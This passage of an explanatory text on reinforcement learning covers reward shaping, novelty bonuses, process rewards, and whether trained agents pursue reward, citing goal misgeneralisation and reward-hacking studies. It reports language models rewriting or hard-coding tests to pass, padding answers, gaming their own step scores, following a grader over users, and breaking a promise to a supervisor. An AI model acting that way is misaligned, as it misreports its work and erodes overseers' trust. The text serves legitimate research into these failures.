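Ng and colleagues therefore used rough estimates. In one of their grids, each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent moves as intended 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that the agent makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, so they based the potential on the number of flags remaining.

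Wiewiora showed that, for some common algorithms, an agent that learns with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but adds Φ to its initial value estimates. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess at the values, which experience then corrects. If the guess is too low, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once, while high initial estimates keep this time polynomial if the environment is deterministic.

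Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko used V* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. With initial estimates of 0, the agent quickly found a good path, but with 1 or −1 it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action, as it does with a step penalty. If they start too low, a bad action with a reward of −0.2 turns out better than estimated, so the agent repeats it. Müller and Kudenko suggest correcting the mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of all non-terminal states.

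Discounting can make the shaping reward negative even when the agent makes progress. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 100 to one of 101 earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, a small penalty for a real improvement, although the total over a whole run is still correct.

### Bonuses for novelty

A designer who can't say what progress looks like can reward the agent for seeing something new. One simple bonus is 1/√n for the n-th visit to a state, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. In a large environment the agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so counting visits doesn't help much. Curiosity methods instead train a network to predict what the agent will see next, and give a bonus that grows with the network's error. Familiar places become predictable and stop earning a bonus.

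Both methods fail when the robot observes random noise. Suppose it passes a television that shows static. Even a screen with only 100 black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, so practically every picture is new and its visit count stays at 1. Predictions don't improve either, because if a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 per step for watching static adds up to 20, twice the reward at the door, so the best policy is to stay in front of the television.

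The designer could reward improvements in prediction instead of prediction errors, since predictions of TV static never improve for long, but real improvement is hard to measure while the network is still learning. Another remedy is to predict only what the agent's actions can affect. This fails if the agent can change the TV channel.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proposes converting such bonuses to potential form. The potential can depend on almost anything, including the history of the run, as long as a condition on the whole episode holds. One way to keep the total unchanged is to give the agent its bonuses as usual and deduct them all on the last step. Without discounting, a robot that watched 50 steps of static would earn 10 and then lose 10 at the end. Watching television is then no longer the best policy, but the robot may still watch for a long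 time before it learns about the final deduction. The deduction also depends on everything the robot has collected, so it is not a Markov reward unless the state includes a running total.

### Scoring the steps of an answer

A language model that solves a maths problem may write dozens of steps and then get a single verifiable reward. A process reward model scores the steps as well. It can be a network trained for this purpose or a general language model that acts as a judge.

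How these scores enter the return matters as well as their accuracy. If each sound step earns 0.9 and the return is the sum of the scores, an argument in three steps earns 2.7 and the same argument spread over ten steps earns 9, so padding its answers increases the language model's return.

In the potential form, Φ would be the estimated probability that the unfinished answer will turn out correct, and the reward for each step would be the change in this estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.2, rises to 0.5, falls to 0.4, and the final answer is correct. Without discounting, the rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which total 0.8. Every correct answer to this question earns a total of 0.8 and every wrong one −0.2, regardless of its length or how impressive its steps look.

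The same property limits how much potentials can help GRPO. If GRPO compares answers only by their total rewards, the potential lowers every total in the group by 0.2, and subtracting the group's average removes the change, so the model still learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. Potential-based step scores can help only if the training method credits each step separately, for example with a value critic.

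Rewards for partial success distinguish between wrong answers, because a wrong answer still gets credit for the intermediate results it reached. Clay and colleagues used such rewards on the competition problem where step grading reached 92% and the outcome reward only 10%. A judge model gave an answer more credit the more intermediate results it reached, up to five. The problem asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A natural first step is to factor the left side into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, with one pair in common, so the answer is 117.

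Step scores made little difference for a copy of the model that had already learned from correct solutions. It started at 27% and reached 86% with the outcome reward and 87% with step scores. But a model can also earn more partial credit without solving the problem. Clay and colleagues had trained another copy to avoid the solution. With step scores, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but none of its 128 sampled answers was correct.

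The results for the film quotation were similar. When the reward depended on how many edits separated an answer from the quotation, one small model reached nearly 50%, compared with 10% when only exact matches were rewarded. For a copy that had already seen examples, the edit-based reward worked worse than the exact one, probably because near misses earned almost as much as the full quotation. The conditions favoured step scores, since there was a single target and a grader built for it. Clay and colleagues note that process reward models have had mixed results elsewhere.

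### When a model learns to please its grader

In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested step scores on longer tasks. Their agents cooked meals in a text game, carried out simulated science experiments and shopped online. After each run, the agent's own language model scored every action +1 or −1 based on the whole run. The table shows average success rates on the three tasks in new environments.

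| Model | Before training | Environment's rewards only | Plus step scores | Plus calibrated step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 23.1% | 22.3% | 27.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.7% | 22.2% | 23.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 9.7% | 20.7% | 21.5% | 23.2% |

Without calibration, step scores added less than one point for two of the three models. The third, LLaMA3-8B, gained five points, almost entirely on the science tasks, where training on the environment's rewards alone had lowered its success rate from 32% to 20%. It gained about one point or less on the other two tasks, so for this model the step scores mostly prevented that drop.

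The agent also learned to exploit its own scores and, like the robot pacing in front of the door, earned rewards without making progress. LLaMA3-8B approved of 81% of the actions that checked which items it was carrying, so each check earned an average of 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. These checks rose from 8.5% of its actions before training to 24.3% after training with uncalibrated scores.

A potential that depended only on the state of the game would add no reward for these checks, because looking at one's possessions doesn't change the state. But the grader, which judged actions, would instead have to estimate how promising each state is. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Clay and colleagues compared their step scores with a potential-based version, so their results don't show how much using a potential would help a language model in practice.

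Yao and colleagues instead added a reward for accurate self-assessment. This reward compares the share of actions that the model approved with the share of the maximum score that it achieved. The reward is +1 if the two shares differ by at most 0.1, and it falls to −1 as the difference grows to 0.6. Adding it lowered the share of inventory checks to 14.3%, still well above the original level.

The agent's success depended heavily on the quality of the step scores. In the cooking game, LLaMA3-8B succeeded 24.5% of the time after training on the environment's rewards alone, 25.6% with uncalibrated step scores, and 28.9% with calibrated ones. With random scores, the rate fell to 19.0%. When Yao and colleagues reversed every score, the agent began to produce nonsense and succeeded only 0.2% of the time, even though the environment still rewarded real progress.

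## Whether a trained agent takes on the goal its reward states

Potential shaping does not change the goal a reward encodes, but it can determine whether an agent learns the task in a reasonable time. This is possible because a reward both encodes what the designer wants, by ranking policies, and changes the agent during training.

A designer can also change the stated goal without changing the training. Suppose the parcel robot's designer adds a reward of 1,000 for opening a hatch on the roof. The best policy is now to open the hatch, but if the robot never gets onto the roof during training, it receives the same rewards as before and learns the same behaviour. Proofs that learning reaches the optimal policy usually exclude this case by assuming that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

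In policy-gradient methods, a family that includes GRPO, the second role is easy to see. After the agent takes action a in state s, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by roughly

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is a small step size and A is the action's advantage. The last factor is the direction in which the action becomes more likely. The reward enters only through A. Once training is over, the robot can work without anyone computing a reward at all.

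### Turner's argument

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner drew two conclusions from this in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". The essay is about policy-gradient training, and its argument has four main premises:

1. A reward strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded action.
2. When a robot earns a reward for throwing away trash, what led to the action is mostly machinery for recognising trash and moving the arm. Unless the robot already chose actions for the sake of reward, training has no such motive to strengthen.
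3. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't single out that motive either. If the goal is the only red object, selection for reward is equally selection for reaching red objects.
4. Suppose a robot that pursues clean floors discovers that pressing a button would give it a reward. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning, so the robot has a reason to leave the button alone.

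Turner concludes that trained agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Turner also concludes that reward is best read as a schedule for reinforcing some behaviours and weakening others, not as utility.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't do both. A language model that hard-codes the answers to a few visible tests doesn't necessarily meet this definition, because it may have learned only to hard-code answers.

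The premises show only that an agent might not value reward, not that it won't. The second premise is doubtful for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this and thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them spontaneously.

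The conclusion about utility is right as a warning, since writing −20 next to a broken vase does not give the robot an aversion to broken vases worth 20 steps. But it goes too far if it means that reward functions cannot state goals, because a designer can still use the parcel rewards to decide which of two trained robots behaves better, whatever the cause of their behavior.

### Planners and long training

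Some agents do optimise reward directly. A robot could store the reward function and a map, and calculate the expected return of each route before setting off. If the designer raised v from 20 to 80, this robot would switch to the long route at once. A robot trained by policy gradients would keep taking the short route until further training changed its policy. Turner accepts that an explicit planner can optimise reward, and limits the argument to methods that don't use one.

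An online reply, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, objects that this limit offers little protection, because a simple training algorithm can produce a network that learns to plan. Evolution doesn't plan, but it produced humans, who do. The example shows that planning can arise without anyone building it in, but not that the planner will aim at what the outer process selected for. Humans plan for many things besides passing on their genes, and Turner uses evolution to make that point.

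*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking as developers scale up reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot has learned to head for red doors, but in one building out of a hundred the right door is blue. The robot loses reward there, so long training pushes against its preference for red. As training tasks become more varied, fewer simple motives earn full reward on all of them, while finding out what the grader rewards and doing that works on almost every task.

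Turner's third premise still applies to motives that never reduced the agent's reward in training, since the reward gives no basis for selecting among them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking. Which of these motives training produces is an empirical question.

### The coin at the end of the level

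The classic experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward stated. The CoastRunners boat had the opposite problem, since it did learn what its reward stated.

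*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent running to the right will presumably reach many coins by accident, and the paper suggests that the small advantage over the baseline may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

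The remedy was to vary the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level. The reward rule was the same as in training without this variation.

These results support Turner's third premise, because the reward favoured coins and right-hand walls equally. They provide little evidence about whether agents come to value reward itself, since a small network trained on one video game has had no opportunity to learn what a reward is.

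### The same reward with different instructions

Researchers can train language models with the same reward but different instructions. Most of this work is about reward hacking, in which a model earns the computed reward without doing the task.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models some numbers and a target, and asked for an arithmetic expression that equals the target. The model returned two files, one with its solution and one with the test, and earned a reward if the test passed. It could earn the reward by solving the problem or by rewriting the test. Of eight models trained directly on this reward, only two learned to cheat.

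Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, one of the previously honest models, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96% of problems. When they removed the cheating examples before this training, its cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of problems. This fits Turner's first premise, since the reward strengthened what the model already tended to try.

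They also tested inoculation prompting, which means asking for or describing the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leaving this text out afterwards. Their text told the model that it could override the test. The model cheated nearly 100% of the time during training but almost never once the text was removed, although cheating would still have passed the test. So the model had not learned a general policy of passing the test by any available means. The method also made correct solutions rarer early in training, and their frequency only partly recovered.

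Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found a much weaker effect. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepted any test function the model wrote, including an empty one. The untrained model never exploited this flaw. The table shows how often the trained model did under four system prompts.

| System prompt at test time | Ordinary training | Inoculation prompting | Persona-preserving penalty |
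|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in ordinary training | 49.8% | 42.7% | 0.2% |
| None | 41.8% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| "Helpful" | 54.7% | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| One that forbids hacking | 53.6% | 39.1% | 0.0% |

The inoculation results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points when there was no system prompt. It isn't clear why the method worked so much better in *Countdown-Code*. The two experiments used different tasks and wording, and Khalifa and colleagues' model had already been trained on examples of the hack.

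The penalty in the last column keeps the answers the model gives without a system prompt close to those of the original model. It adds a term to the training objective but does not change the grader's reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports a similar result from limiting how much training can change the model's internal representation of the prompt. Hacking stayed below 3% on three tasks where standard training produced up to 100%.

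### Why the instructions matter

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal explanation for inoculation. Let π₀ be the model before training and y a possible response. The instruction by itself changes the log-probability of y by

log π₀(y | prompt with the instruction) − log π₀(y | ordinary prompt).

Training has to supply only the rest of the change. Suppose the training signal favours a model that hacks 90% of the time. Training has to multiply the odds of a hack by 891 if the model starts at 1% under the ordinary prompt, but by only 6 if the instruction alone raises the rate to 60%. The model's general inclination to hack needs to change much less in the second case.

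This would explain a pattern that Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* when they trained models to imitate fixed sets of responses. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally did more to stop models learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. The explanation is incomplete because small changes in wording had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

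The training context also affects how widely a behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours under 15 system prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

Behaviour that inoculation confines to certain prompts remains in the model. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on programming answers that hard-coded the test results. Without inoculation, the model hard-coded 96% of its answers to new problems. Inoculation with added clean examples lowered this to 5%, but the rate rose to 76% when a user typed the training instruction. They then replaced the English instruction with an invented token that users cannot type. When a user typed the English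 instruction, the model now hard-coded 30% of its answers, about as often as the original model. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment, so it is not a general way to separate a behaviour from its reward. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train some Claude models.

### Testing for reward-seeking directly

A model that wants to help users and one that wants a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a coding style f and a company leadership that prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

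(share of f when the grader rewards f) − (share of f when the grader rewards the opposite).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader when the grader and users conflict. The conflict matters because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's older o3 model from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed little. The growth was clear in some evaluations but uncertain in others.

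They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In a further test, the gap for one coding style was 33 percentage points for an ordinary open-weight model and 86 points for a version trained to hack rewards. For a second model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

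This is evidence against a strong reading of Turner's first conclusion, since reinforcement learning made these models more responsive to what they believed the grader wanted. It doesn't show that the models value reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately also count models that please the grader in order to achieve something else. In the promise test, pleasing the grader also meant completing the task, so the models didn't face Turner's choice between the two. One of Højmark and colleagues' examples comes closer to that choice. A user asked for an odd number, stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model knowingly disregarded the user's request. They selected this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such choices are.

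### Expected reward inside the network

If a network pursued reward, one would expect it to represent reward somewhere. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. Less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they call value neurons, were enough for this prediction. Activity in other neurons tracked sudden changes in the chance of success, rising when the model found a key step and falling when it made an error.

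When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, one model's score on a maths test fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons hardly changed the score. In the one layer where they also tested factual recall, zeroing the value neurons had little effect on it. They call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may just be ones with unusually large activity.

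Even if the finding holds, a model can predict success without pursuing reward. The reward here was 1 for a correct answer, so a neuron that tracks correctness would look the same as one that tracks reward. A model could also use an estimate of its chances of success to decide when to check its work, without valuing the reward.

Experiments that change a model's representation of the grader give more direct evidence about its motives. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. In the environments Anthropic tested, steering the model's activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

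### What follows for the expressivity theorems

The theorems about Markov rewards show which policy orderings such a reward can express, and therefore which goals a designer could give to a perfect maximiser. They don't predict which goals training will produce. A trained agent can fail to take on a goal that a Markov reward expresses, or can take on one that no Markov reward could express.

Suppose a robot should heat exactly one of two rooms. No reward function can rank both ways of doing this above heating both rooms or neither. But a designer can reward one of the two acceptable policies, and the robot may well learn it. An agent can therefore behave acceptably even when no reward function expresses the whole task. In CoinRun, by contrast, a reward for reaching the coin expresses the goal correctly in every level, but the agent still ran past the coin.

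Results about when two reward functions are equivalent are more useful for understanding training. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, a reward for touching it and a reward for reaching the end give every policy the same return. The reward therefore cannot favour one goal over the other, however long the agent trains on those levels, and which goal it learns depends on what the network learns most easily. If the coin appears even a short way from the end, the two rewards differ on transitions the agent experiences, and training can begin to favour one goal over the other.
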